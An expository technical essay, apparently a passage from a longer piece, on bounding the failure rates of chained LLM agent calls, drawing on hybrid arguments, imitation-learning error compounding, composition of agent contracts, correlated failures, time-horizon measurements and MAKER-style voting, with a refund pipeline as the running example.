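*Sequences of Games* (Shoup, 2004) presents such proofs as a series of games between an attacker and a system, each slightly different from the one before. One of its methods relies on what Shoup calls the Difference Lemma: if two events A and B coincide except when a failure F happens, their probabilities differ by at most P[F]. The coupling proof uses the same fact, with F as the event that the match breaks. Shoup also advises defining all the games on the same probability space, as a coupling does for two agents, so that there is one failure event to analyse instead of two corresponding ones.

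The order in which a team replaces ideal calls with real ones affects what an engineer has to measure. If the team starts with the first call, each newly replaced call receives input from real calls, so its difference from the ideal call has to be small on that input. If the team starts with the last call, each newly replaced call receives ideal input. The real calls after it process the output of both versions in the same way, so they cannot increase the distance. The engineer can therefore bound the change in the failure probability by measuring only on the ideal system's inputs.

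Adding up differences works better in cryptography because the differences there are *negligible*. Shoup defines a negligible quantity as one that becomes smaller than the inverse of any polynomial in the *security parameter* once that parameter is large enough. *Hybrid Arguments* (Kang, 2014) allows the number of hybrids to grow polynomially with the same parameter. If every difference has the same negligible bound, the sum is still negligible. For example, a million replacements that each change the attacker's chances by at most 2⁻⁴⁰ change them by less than one in a million in total.

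*Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations* (Joy of Cryptography, 2021), a textbook chapter, compares the security parameter to a knob that makes a brute-force attack exponentially harder with each turn. A language model has no setting that shrinks its ε in this way. An agent's ε is a measured constant, and if it is 0.01, the differences from a hundred replacements can add up to 1, the entire range of probability. An agent's specification therefore has to state the run length, even though this can be a technicality in a cryptographic proof.

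### When differences grow more slowly

The worst case requires a difference that is obvious when it appears, such as a payment the reference would never make. Most differences between two versions of a model are probably subtler. If one version approves 50% of requests and the other 51%, a single approval is almost no evidence of which version made it, and even a hundred decisions leave considerable doubt.

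*Relative entropy* measures this kind of difference. For distributions P and Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is the average strength of the evidence for P over Q when the observations come from P. By the *chain rule*, the relative entropy between two distributions over traces is the sum of the expected relative entropies at each step, averaged over the histories that P produces. *Pinsker's inequality* then converts the total into a total variation distance:

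d(P, Q) ≤ √(D(P‖Q)/2).

Suppose one system chooses between two options with probabilities 0.50 and 0.50, and another with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. The relative entropy between them is about 0.0002 per step, or 0.02 after 100 steps, so the distance between their traces is at most √(0.02/2) = 0.10. The coupling bound, calculated from the distance of 0.01 at each step, is 0.63. If the steps are independent, the true distance is about 0.08. The relative entropy bound grows with the square root of the run length, so it doubles when the run is four times as long.

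The relative-entropy bound helps less with the earlier refund decision, where the probability of approval falls from 0.70 to 0.69 and the probability of passing the case to a human rises from 0.10 to 0.11. The relative entropy is about 0.00054 per decision, which gives a distance of at most 0.16 after 100 decisions. The relative entropy is higher here because part of the shift falls on a less common outcome. For a small shift δ in an event of probability p, it is roughly δ²/(2p(1 − p)), so the same shift produces a larger relative entropy when the event is rare.

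The advantage disappears if the reference never produces the event. Suppose the reference never pays a wrong account and the implementation does so with probability 0.01 at each step. The relative entropy of the implementation from the reference is infinite, because only the implementation can make a wrong payment. The relative entropy of the reference from the implementation is −ln(0.99), or about 0.01 per step, and Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.71 after 100 steps. This is worse than the coupling bound of 0.63, which is exact in this case.

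A team that moves a pinned model to new hardware could therefore reasonably use relative entropy to show that ordinary choices have hardly changed. For wrong payments and other rare failures, the team should assume that small differences add up over a run.

### When costs grow faster

These bounds all limit the probability of an event, such as at least one wrong payment in a run. The total cost of a run behaves differently because one mistake can cause many others.

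Suppose an agent processes refunds in batches of 100, and at each refund it has a 0.1% chance of shifting the table of account numbers by one row. If it does, that payment and every later one in the batch go to the wrong customer. A batch has a 9.5% chance of containing a wrong payment, slightly less than 100 × 0.001, and contains about 4.9 wrong payments on average. Doubling the batch size to 200 roughly doubles the chance of a wrong payment, to 18%, but raises the average number of wrong payments almost fourfold, to about 18.8.

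Researchers in *imitation learning*, which trains a system to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations, have studied this effect since at least 2010. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains the system to predict the expert's action at each point of the demonstrations. Let ε be the resulting error rate per step, measured on the expert's own histories, and let T be the length of a run. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the standard bound on the extra cost as a constant times

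R · T · ε,

where R is the largest possible total cost of a run. If a run simply succeeds or fails, R is 1 and the bound grows linearly with T, as the coupling bound does. If every step can cost up to 1, R equals T and the bound becomes εT². The learner leaves the expert's path with probability of up to about εT, and it may then pay for a mistake at every remaining step. As Foster and colleagues recount, Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the bound is tight even for environments with only three states.

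The table-shifting agent would have a measured error rate of 0.1% in a test that replays old records, because the table in those records is always correct. In an actual run, it is wrong every time after its first mistake. Quantization tests that feed a compressed model only the original's text also fail to measure how the model behaves after its own mistakes. If an agent's error rate were at most 0.1% after every possible history, including histories that already contain mistakes, the expected number of wrong payments in a batch of 100 would be at most 0.1.

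Ross and Bagnell's result left open whether a better learning method could avoid the quadratic growth. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that no method can avoid it in general if the learner has only recorded demonstrations, even when the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Interaction with the expert can help. In the DAgger algorithm, the learner acts and the expert states what it would have done in each resulting situation, including those that only the learner's mistakes produce.

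In *hybrid argument*, Irpan (2016) points out that the proof for DAgger has the same structure as a cryptographic replacement argument. Each hybrid follows the learner for i steps and the expert for the rest, so neighbouring hybrids differ in one action. Their results are close if the expert can recover from a single wrong action. Foster and colleagues use μ for the most harm one such action can do, and DAgger's bound grows with μT instead of T². For the refund pipeline, μ is low if the worst mistake is a badly worded draft that a person can correct, and high if the agent can corrupt the account table.

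Foster and colleagues also found that recorded demonstrations can work better than the earlier theory suggested. They train the learner with *log loss*, which penalizes it by −ln q when it gives probability q to the expert's action. Language models use the same loss to learn to predict text. The total log loss over a demonstration depends on the probability the learner gives to the whole sequence of actions. This total therefore directly limits the chance that the learner and the expert disagree at any point in a run, and the analysis avoids the extra factor of T that comes from adding up the errors at separate steps.

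If the expert never randomizes and the learner uses the same parameters at every step, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total loss at a fixed level grows only linearly with T. The 2020 lower bound still stands because it concerns learners that may need a separate rule for every step. The older inequality also remains correct, since the improvement is in how much training it takes to make errors rare. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the learner's loss as a share of the total reward did not increase as runs became longer.

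This improvement may not carry over to a sampled reference system. When the expert's actions are random, Foster and colleagues prove that the required number of demonstrations can still grow with T², even for a learner that shares its parameters. Growth is linear if the expert's random choices have little effect on later costs. A team that trains a new agent on recordings of an old one should therefore check whether any of the old agent's random choices had large consequences.

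Errors can grow faster than quadratically when actions are continuous, as in steering a robot. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with the length of the run, and that longer demonstrations do not prevent this. The result doesn't contradict the coupling bound. A learner that takes continuous actions almost never matches the expert exactly, so the relevant error is the size of a deviation rather than its probability. An unstable system can multiply that size at every step. Tool calls are discrete, so the result does not apply directly to the refund pipeline.

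### A martingale analysis of tool-using agents

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about long runs. They give each response a *distortion* Δₜ between 0 and 1, which combines missing or incorrect facts with a difference in meaning. D(T) is the sum of these distortions over T tool calls. They report that D(T) grows linearly and deviates from its expected value by an amount of order √T, which they say rules out exponential failures.

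Their proof follows the forecast Zₜ = E[D(T) | the first t responses]. This is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. They assume that a response's influence on later distortions fades geometrically, with a factor β for each further call. One response can then change the forecast by at most c = 1 + α/(1 − β), where α ≤ 1 measures how strongly responses react to earlier ones. A standard inequality for martingales with limited steps gives, with probability at least 1 − η,

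D(T) < E[D(T)] + c√(2T ln(1/η)).

The √T term limits only how far a run's total distortion departs from its expected value, which can itself be as large as T. An agent that gets every answer completely wrong would still satisfy the theorem, because its distortion would be T on every run and never deviate from the mean. The last line of one proof in the appendix omits the expected value, which makes the total itself appear to be of order √T. The total could not grow exponentially in any case, because it is a sum of T numbers between 0 and 1.

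In the experiments, distortion grew by about 0.5 per call. Over ten calls, total distortion averaged 5.26 for Qwen2-7B and 4.92 for Llama-3-8B, out of a possible 10. This is evidence that the average growth was steady for these small models on these tasks, but the rate is not reassuring for an agent that handles money. The measure also penalizes harmless rewording, so part of the distortion may not be error. Fan and colleagues report that a greater weight on meaning "reduces distortion by 80%", but the weight is part of the measure, and changing it does not change the agent's answers.

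The deviation the theorem allows is also too large to be informative at these lengths. With β = 0.7 and α = 1, c is about 4.3, and the deviation allowed at 95% confidence after ten calls is about 33.5, more than three times the largest possible total. If the mean grows by 0.5 per call, the theorem adds no information until a run exceeds about 450 calls, while the longest chains in the experiments had 60.

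For their plots, Fan and colleagues replace c² ≈ 18.8 with about 1.1. They justify this partly by noting that late responses can influence fewer later calls, and they report that few runs crossed the resulting limits. But accounting for the smaller influence of late responses in the proof only lowers the deviation after ten calls to about 26. The published limits are also hard to reconcile with their formula. At ten calls, the smaller constant gives a deviation of 8.1. Qwen's stated limit of 9.15 therefore leaves only about 1.05 for the expected total, a fifth of the measured average. Using the measured average would raise the limit to 13.4, above the maximum of 10.

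The assumption of fading influence matters most for the refund pipeline. It may be reasonable for a series of factual questions, where an early slip in wording has little effect ten questions later. It fails for the agent that shifts the account table, because that agent's first mistake affects the last payment in the batch as much as the next one. Fan and colleagues recommend checking against an authoritative source about every nine calls, since 0.7⁹ is about 0.04. That interval depends on the assumed rate of fading, so these checks don't protect against a mistake whose effects do not fade unless they cover the account table.

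## Combining guarantees across chained agents

The shop has no trusted reference system from which to measure the refund pipeline's distance, so it has to use guarantees about the five calls to show that the pipeline meets its 1% target. Each guarantee is a *contract* that states what a call assumes about its input and how likely its output is to be correct when those assumptions hold. For example, the decision call's contract might assume that the earlier calls found the right order and policy, and guarantee a correct decision in at least 99.8% of such cases.

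### The exact chain rule

Let Sᵢ be the event that call i does its job correctly. The probability that all five calls succeed is

P[S₁ ∩ … ∩ S₅] = P[S₁] · P[S₂ | S₁] · P[S₃ | S₁ ∩ S₂] · … · P[S₅ | S₁ ∩ … ∩ S₄].

A chain's success rate is the product of each call's success rate on the requests that every earlier call handled correctly, however the calls depend on one another. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests the first call handles 998 correctly, and that 996 of those also get through the second call, 993 through the third, 992 through the fourth and 990 through the fifth. The factors are 998/1000, 996/998, 993/996, 992/993 and 990/992. When they are multiplied, the intermediate counts cancel, leaving 990/1000.

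The factors suit contracts because each one describes a call's behaviour on good input. If the decision call approves the wrong amount and the payment call pays exactly that amount, only the decision call has broken its contract. But the third factor is the decision call's success rate on the inputs that the first two calls give it, which may be quite different from its success rate in some other test.

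The product can understate how often the pipeline issues the correct refund, since a later call sometimes repairs an earlier mistake. It can also overstate that rate if the contracts leave a gap. For example, if the policy database is out of date and no contract covers that, all five calls can satisfy their contracts and the customer can still get the wrong refund.

### Dividing the 1% target

Let εᵢ be the highest failure rate that the shop allows call i, given that the earlier calls succeeded. Every run with a failure has a first failure. The probability that it occurs at call i is the probability of getting that far times the probability of failing there, which is at most εᵢ. Only one call can be the first to fail, so these probabilities add:

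P[at least one call fails] ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + ε₄ + ε₅.

Five budgets of 0.2% therefore meet the 1% target, with no assumption of independence. If every call fails at exactly its permitted rate, the chain rule gives a failure rate of 1 − 0.998⁵, or 0.996%. Adding the budgets overstates this by only 0.004 percentage points, so the shop would gain almost nothing from a more elaborate calculation.

The sum is also valid if εᵢ limits a call's overall failure rate, including runs in which an earlier call failed. This form is the *union bound*, which limits the probability that at least one of several events occurs to the sum of their probabilities.

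The budgets need not be equal. Judging whether a complaint is justified is probably harder than retrieving a policy, so the shop could allow the decision call 0.6% and the other four calls 0.1% each. It also needs separate budgets for its worst failures. The tolerance statement allows payments to a wrong account in at most 0.1% of runs. The first call can cause such a payment by picking the wrong order, and the fourth can cause one by misdirecting the payment, so these two calls have to share the 0.1%, whatever their general budgets are.

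### The composition theorem in Agent Behavioral Contracts

Bhardwaj proves a version of the chain rule for agents with (p, δ, k) contracts, under four conditions. When agent A passes its output to agent B, the combined contract keeps A's preconditions, requires the invariants of both agents, and adds a *handoff invariant* that must hold at the moment of transfer. For the refund pipeline, the handoff invariant could require that the approved amount arrives unchanged and in the right currency.

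| Condition | What it requires | Example from the refund pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Interface compatibility | B accepts the type of output that A produces. | The decision call outputs the amount as a number, and the payment call expects a number. |
| Assumption discharge | A's postcondition and the handoff invariant together imply B's preconditions. | A correct decision that arrives intact gives the payment call a valid order and amount. |
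| Governance consistency | B's rules forbid no action that A's rules allow. | The policy call may read the order database, and so may the decision call. |
| Recovery independence | After A corrects itself, the state still meets B's preconditions. | If the decision call revises an amount, the payment call receives only the new one. |

The third condition is too strict for this pipeline because it rules out chaining the payment and reply calls. The payment call may send money, but a careful shop would forbid the reply call from doing so, and the combined contract applies both agents' rules to every action. Applying each agent's rules only to that agent's actions would fix this.

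The second condition has a gap when contracts tolerate small deviations. A's postcondition requires all its invariants to hold at the end, including the soft ones. But an agent can satisfy a (p, δ, k) contract with some soft constraints still failing at its last step. A may therefore satisfy its contract and still give B an input that violates B's preconditions. The shop can avoid this by using hard constraints for everything the next call relies on.

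For the probabilities, let p_A and p_B be the success probabilities in the two contracts, and p_h the probability that the handoff invariant holds. The theorem states that the chain satisfies the combined contract with probability at least

p_A · p_h · p_B.

This needs a fifth condition, *conditional independence*. Once the handoff has delivered a compliant input, B's chance of success must not depend on what happened inside A:

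P(E_B | E_A ∩ E_h) = P(E_B | E_h),

where E_A, E_h and E_B are the events that A, the handoff and B succeed. The exact chain rule shows what else the theorem needs. Its second factor is P(E_h | E_A), so p_h must come from runs in which A succeeded. Its third factor concerns the inputs that A really hands over, so p_B must be valid for those inputs and not only for the ones in B's own tests. Conditional independence guarantees neither.

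Bhardwaj's example is a chain of five agents that each succeed with probability 0.95, joined by four handoffs that each succeed with probability 0.98. Multiplying these rates gives 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴, or about 0.71. If each rate is conditional on everything earlier having succeeded, 0.71 follows from the chain rule alone. If they are overall success rates, different components might fail on different runs, so the guarantee falls to 1 − 5 × 0.05 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.67. The gap of four percentage points is much larger than in the refund pipeline because the failure rates are higher.

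The handoffs also use up part of the target. With five calls and four handoffs, the shop has nine possible points of failure, so equal budgets would be about 0.11% each. It can instead count a bad handoff as a failure of the receiving call and keep five budgets of 0.2%, as long as its tests include the real transfer.

### Four bounds for layered checks

Bensalem and colleagues combine guarantees for an architecture with three layers. The user layer checks an agent's plan against the request and the rules, the operational layer checks that current conditions are within the agent's operational design domain, and the functional layer monitors execution. A run is safe only if all three succeed. Let p_U, p_O and p_F be their success probabilities, and F_U, F_O and F_F the events that they fail. The paper gives four formulas:

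- **B1:** P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2
- **B2:** P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2 + P(F_U ∩ F_O) + P(F_U ∩ F_F) + P(F_O ∩ F_F)
- **B3:** P(safe) = 1 − P(F_U ∪ F_O ∪ F_F)
- **B4:** P(safe) = p_U · p_{O|U} · p_{F|OU}

B1 is the union bound written in terms of success, and B4 is the chain rule, with p_{O|U} standing for the operational layer's success probability given that the user layer succeeded. B2, which is meant to improve on B1 by allowing for overlapping failures, is wrong. If three layers always fail together, with probability 0.1, B1 gives 0.7. B2 adds 0.1 for each of the three pairs of layers, so it guarantees safety with probability 1.0, when the true probability is 0.9.

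The exact formula for three events counts a run in which all three layers fail as one failure, so it subtracts the probability of such a run once. B1 subtracts it three times, once for each layer. B2 then adds it back three times, once for each pair of layers, which cancels the subtraction entirely. B2 is therefore too high by exactly the probability that all three layers fail, so it is an upper bound.

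The error appears in the paper's own example, a care robot whose three layers have success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. Bensalem and colleagues assume that each pair of layers fails together in 2% of runs and all three in 0.4%. They obtain 0.770 from B1, 0.830 from B2 and 0.826 from B3, so their "lower bound", B2, exceeds the exact value, B3, by 0.004.

A valid correction, known as Hunter's bound, adds back only some of the pairs. The chosen pairs must form a *tree*, meaning that they connect all the layers without forming a loop:

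P(at least one fails) ≤ Σ P(Fᵢ) − Σ P(Fᵢ ∩ Fⱼ), with the second sum over pairs in the tree.

Hunter's bound follows from adding the layers one at a time. Each new layer adds at most its own failure probability minus its overlap with one layer already included. Three layers allow two such subtractions, because the third pair would close a loop. For the care robot, the bound is 0.770 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.81, safely below 0.826. When the three layers always fail together, the bound is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, which is exact. The tree whose pairs have the largest total overlap gives the best bound.

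For the refund pipeline, suppose each of the five calls fails in 0.2% of all runs, and both calls in each of the four neighbouring pairs fail together in 0.1%. The total failure rate is then at most 1% − 0.4% = 0.6%. The shop would need good evidence for the joint failure rates, because overestimating them would make this bound too low.

B3 and B4 are both exact, so they should agree, but for the care robot B3 gives 0.826 and B4 gives 0.857. They differ because Bensalem and colleagues chose the illustrative conditional probabilities (0.94 and 0.96) separately from the joint failures. The joint failures imply conditional probabilities of about 0.916 and 0.949, which bring B4 down to 0.826. A team that estimates these quantities from different data sets could easily make the same mistake, so comparing the two formulas is a useful check.

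A chain cannot succeed more often than its weakest part. In another calculation, Bensalem and colleagues lower the operational layer's success probability from 0.90 to 0.75. Even with the other two layers raised to 0.99, B1 is 0.73, below the original 0.77. The shop can move budget from one call to another, but if the decision call fails on 1.5% of requests, improving the other calls will not meet the 1% target unless another component catches the decision call's mistakes.

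### Shared models and correlated failures

The two papers seem to disagree about components that run on the same language model. Bhardwaj warns that the components' shared weaknesses can make the product rule "optimistic", while Bensalem and colleagues write that positive correlation makes their bounds "pessimistic". Which is right depends on whether every component must succeed or one can make up for another's failure.

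Suppose 2% of refund requests are written in heavy slang. Each of the five calls fails on 10% of these requests, independently of the other calls, and never fails on the rest, so its overall failure rate is 0.2%. All five succeed with probability 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9⁵, so at least one fails in 0.82% of runs. The product rule gives 0.996%, a slight overestimate, because several failures often fall on the same run and count as only one failed run.

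Now suppose a second call checks the refund decision, and a wrong decision gets through only if both calls fail. With the same failure rates, the product rule gives a probability of 0.002², or 4 in a million. The actual probability is 0.02 × 0.1², or 200 in a million, because both calls have difficulty with slang. Wrong decisions therefore get through fifty times as often as the product rule predicts. Voting among several copies of a model has the same weakness.

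Bensalem and colleagues are therefore right about their own setting, where every layer must succeed. Bhardwaj's theorem also concerns a chain in which every agent must succeed, so positive correlation makes its product conservative; his warning would be right for redundant checks instead. The product for a chain can be too high if success at one stage makes failure at the next more likely. For example, short messages might be easy for the first call to read but give the decision call too little information. Bhardwaj's recommended alternative for shared models, p_A + p_B · p_h − 1, also covers this case if p_B is B's success rate after a successful handoff.

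Bensalem and colleagues also caution that a higher rate of joint failure raises B2 while the "true system risk" increases. If each layer's own failure rate stays the same, more overlap between failures lowers the chance that at least one layer fails but raises the chance that all of them fail at once. The latter is the relevant risk if the layers are supposed to catch one another's mistakes.

Bhardwaj writes that agents satisfy conditional independence when they use separate model instances or different providers. That seems too generous, since a confusing request can cause two unrelated models to fail. Separate runs of one agent also tend to fail on the same tasks. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) describes what Nguyen and Fithian found in data from METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do. When an agent attempted a task several times, all its attempts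 had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted if the attempts were independent.

### When a handoff changes the inputs

A team might test the decision call on neat summaries that its engineers wrote by hand. In the pipeline, the call receives summaries from another model, which may be longer, vaguer or occasionally wrong. Let D be the distribution of inputs in the test, D′ the distribution in the pipeline, and f(x) the call's failure probability on input x. Two bounds limit how much worse the call can do:

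Σ D′(x) f(x) ≤ Σ D(x) f(x) + d(D, D′)

Σ D′(x) f(x) ≤ r · Σ D(x) f(x), if D′(x) ≤ r · D(x) for every x.

The first uses the total variation distance d. If the call fails on 0.2% of test inputs and the distributions are 5% apart, it may fail on up to 5.2% of pipeline inputs. This happens when inputs on which the call always fails replace 5% of the inputs, all ones on which it never fails. The second uses the largest *density ratio* r, which is the largest factor by which any input is more common in the pipeline than in the test. With a ratio of 3, the call fails on at most 0.6% of pipeline inputs, because the inputs that cause failures are at most three times as common as in the test.

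These shifts could push the shop's failure rate above its 1% target. If each of the five calls fails on 0.2% of its test inputs, and the last four receive inputs at a distance of 5% from those they were tested on, the guaranteed limit on failures rises from 1% to 21%. With a density ratio of 3 at each handoff instead, the limit is 2.6%, and bringing it back to 1% would require the four later calls to fail on no more than about 0.067% of their test inputs.

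The density ratio gives the better result here, but it is infinite if the pipeline can produce even one input that the test could not. A combined bound still applies in that case. If the ratio is at most 3 except on inputs that make up 0.1% of the pipeline's traffic, the failure rate is at most 3 × 0.2% + 0.1% = 0.7%.

Estimating either quantity is hard when the handoff is free text. Almost every message is unique, so two samples may share no messages even if they come from the same distribution. Grouping similar messages makes the comparison possible but could hide differences that affect the next call. A handoff with a few fixed fields, such as an order number, a complaint category and an amount, is easier to compare and can vary in fewer unexpected ways.

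The simplest remedy is to test each call inside the pipeline. The team runs the real earlier calls, keeps the runs in which they succeeded, and measures the next call on their outputs. This estimates the conditional success probability used in the chain rule. Even if the team includes runs in which an earlier call failed, the error is small. If the decision call fails in 0.2% of all runs and the two earlier calls both succeed in 99.6%, its failure rate on good input is at most 0.2%/0.996, or about 0.201%.

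Such a measurement is valid only until an earlier call changes. In the two-agent experiment from the sequel to *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, a better first agent cut the second agent's failure rate from 37% to 6%. If those rates are accurate, the first bound implies that the two input distributions were at least 0.31 apart. Swapping the first agents in the other direction would have raised the second agent's failure rate about sixfold, even with the second agent unchanged.

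### Do failures accumulate at a constant rate?

It would be convenient if an agent's failure rate per unit of work were constant, because one number would then predict its success on tasks of any length. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed such a model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If a long task is a series of steps and each can end the attempt, success declines exponentially:

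P[success on a task of length t] = 2^(−t/h).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the agent's *half-life*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR calls h the 50% *time horizon*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, t is how long the task takes someone with little prior knowledge of the project, such as a new employee, and most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

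*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. But an agent with a very long 50% horizon can still have a short horizon at high reliability. If its failure rate is constant, its horizon for 99% success is h · log₂(1/0.99), or about 1.45% of h, where h is the half-life, or 50% horizon. An agent that completes 27-hour tasks half the time would therefore reach 99% success only on tasks of about 23 minutes.

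This model predicts that the horizon for 80% success is about a third of the horizon for 50%, but METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that it was four to six times shorter. The study had too few tasks to measure horizons at 95% with confidence. Part of the discrepancy may come from the curve that METR fits to its results, which METR (2026) found to be very sensitive to performance on the easiest tasks. For recent models, other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Changes of that size could easily reduce a ratio of five to three.

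By February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had concluded that the rate probably isn't constant. He relied on an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with the *Weibull* curve

P[success on a task of length t] = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

The parameter λ sets the scale. When k = 1, the failure rate is constant, and when k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. For the agent with a 27-hour horizon, lowering k from 1 to 0.6 reduces the 99% horizon from 23 minutes to about 84 seconds. However, METR's own curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve, and it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord therefore calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

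These curves compare different tasks, so they may reveal little about what happens during one task. Zhao shows that the failure rate can appear to fall even when it is constant within every task. Suppose that, at every length, half of the tasks have a half-life of one hour for a certain agent and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. The agent succeeds on 75% of one-hour tasks, 47% of ten-hour tasks and 46% of eleven-hour tasks. The success rate drops by 25 percentage points in the first hour but by less than half a point in the eleventh, because by then nearly all the successes come from the easier tasks. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant but differing failure rates, a Weibull fit gave k = 0.53, close to the value Ord found persuasive.

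Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate is constant during a task. If it is, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a similar two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. If the rate rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two one-hour runs should both succeed more often than one two-hour run.

Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. In none of the main analyses did a model's 95% confidence interval point clearly to a falling rate. In the older release, the intervals for the five strongest models all pointed to a rising rate. Most of the strongest models in the newer release also appeared to have a rising rate, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on.

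The test is valid only if the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. If longer tasks are also harder in other ways, they would produce the same pattern as a rising failure rate. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers one such explanation, treating a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's. Its model fits the data about as well as a constant failure rate does. On that view, METR's curves don't measure how failures accumulate.

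*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) varied the number of steps directly. It tested nine models, all older or smaller than today's best, on four kinds of artificial task with up to 32 steps. Mittal compared three curves for how success declines as steps are added, and a constant failure rate per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the others, success stayed high and then dropped suddenly.

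Such drops are clear in the fourth kind of task, where the model had to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight and 13% with sixteen. If the success rate per link were constant, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time with sixteen, the square of its success rate with eight. The reported percentages could come from as few as 15 runs per length, but even then a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

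Mittal's other evidence for a rising failure rate is weaker. In long runs, step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. But models rarely recovered after a mistake, so many of the later steps came from runs that had already gone wrong. If each step had a constant 10% chance of causing the first mistake and every later step were then wrong, average accuracy would still fall throughout the run. A test of whether the failure rate rises should count, at each step, only the runs that were correct up to that point.

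The shop therefore should not infer its pipeline's reliability from a model's time horizon. Suppose a new employee needs ten minutes to process a refund, and the model has a 27-hour horizon. Under a constant failure rate, the model would fail on about 0.4% of refunds, well within the target. The Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts about 3.2%, more than three times the target. With additive budgets, the shop doesn't have to choose between these curves, because it measures each call's failure rate on the inputs that call receives.

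## Retries, voting and recovery between calls

The shop's additive budgets assume that no mistake is corrected. A pipeline can do better by correcting a call's output before the next call uses it. It can sample several answers and choose one by vote, have a checker accept or reject each answer, or let the agent repair its own mistakes. These methods work well when errors vary between attempts, but much less well when the model repeats the same error.

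### Voting until one answer leads

Suppose a call has one correct answer and one plausible wrong one, and each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The pipeline keeps sampling until one answer leads by k votes. If the correct answer wins after j wrong votes, there were k + j correct ones, so that sequence of votes has probability p^(k+j) · (1 − p)^j. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(k+j) · p^j. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever j is. Every winning sequence has such a partner, so the total probabilities of the two results have the same ratio, and

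P[correct answer wins] = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system built on this rule. The table applies the formula with p = 0.99 to a task of 1,048,575 steps, the length of the paper's main experiment.

| Lead required | Chance of an error at each step | Chance of no error in the whole task | Average votes per step |
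|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising the required lead from 3 votes to 4 takes only a third more calls. Each vote added to the lead divides the error rate by about 99, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting works best on small steps, because MAKER counts two answers as the same only if they match exactly. If one call had to produce 1,000 moves and got each right 99% of the time, only about one sample in 23,000 would be correct. The pipeline would typically need tens of thousands of samples before the correct answer received even a second vote. Meyerson and colleagues therefore gave each call a single move.

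### MAKER's million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Each call received the rules, a correct strategy, the previous move and the current positions of the disks, and returned the next move and the new positions. MAKER required a lead of three votes before accepting an answer. It also discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, which the researchers call *red-flagging*. The run finished without an error.

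The model's error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for responses of up to about 700 tokens and around 1 in 10 for longer ones. At 1 in 1,000, a system that made one call per move would probably fail within the first few thousand moves. With a lead of three votes, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of finishing the puzzle if errors are independent.

The run needed at least three responses per move, or more than three million in total, so the choice of model had a large effect on cost. Meyerson and colleagues estimated the full cost for each candidate from its error rate, token price and typical response length. Among the proprietary models, gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected total, although gpt-4.1-nano cost less per token and o3-mini made fewer errors. They estimated that this choice saved thousands of dollars. Voting beyond the first three rounds added almost nothing to the cost because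 so few moves were still undecided.

Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's own account of the run, suggests that similar systems could work in hospitals, factories and governments. The experiment is strong evidence that voting can make a model carry out a known procedure reliably, but much weaker evidence that voting would help with tasks where nobody can write the procedure into the prompt. In the refund pipeline, voting suits the order number, the decision and the amount, but not the reply to the customer, since two good replies rarely match word for word.

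Less accurate models need far more votes. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, proved a lower limit on the number of model calls N for a family of n-step tasks in which nothing later in the run reveals an earlier mistake. Let γ, which is at most one half, be the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of the likeliest wrong one. A method that only samples answers at the current step, and can't revise earlier steps, needs

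E[N] ≥ (n / 4γ²) · ln(n / 8δ)

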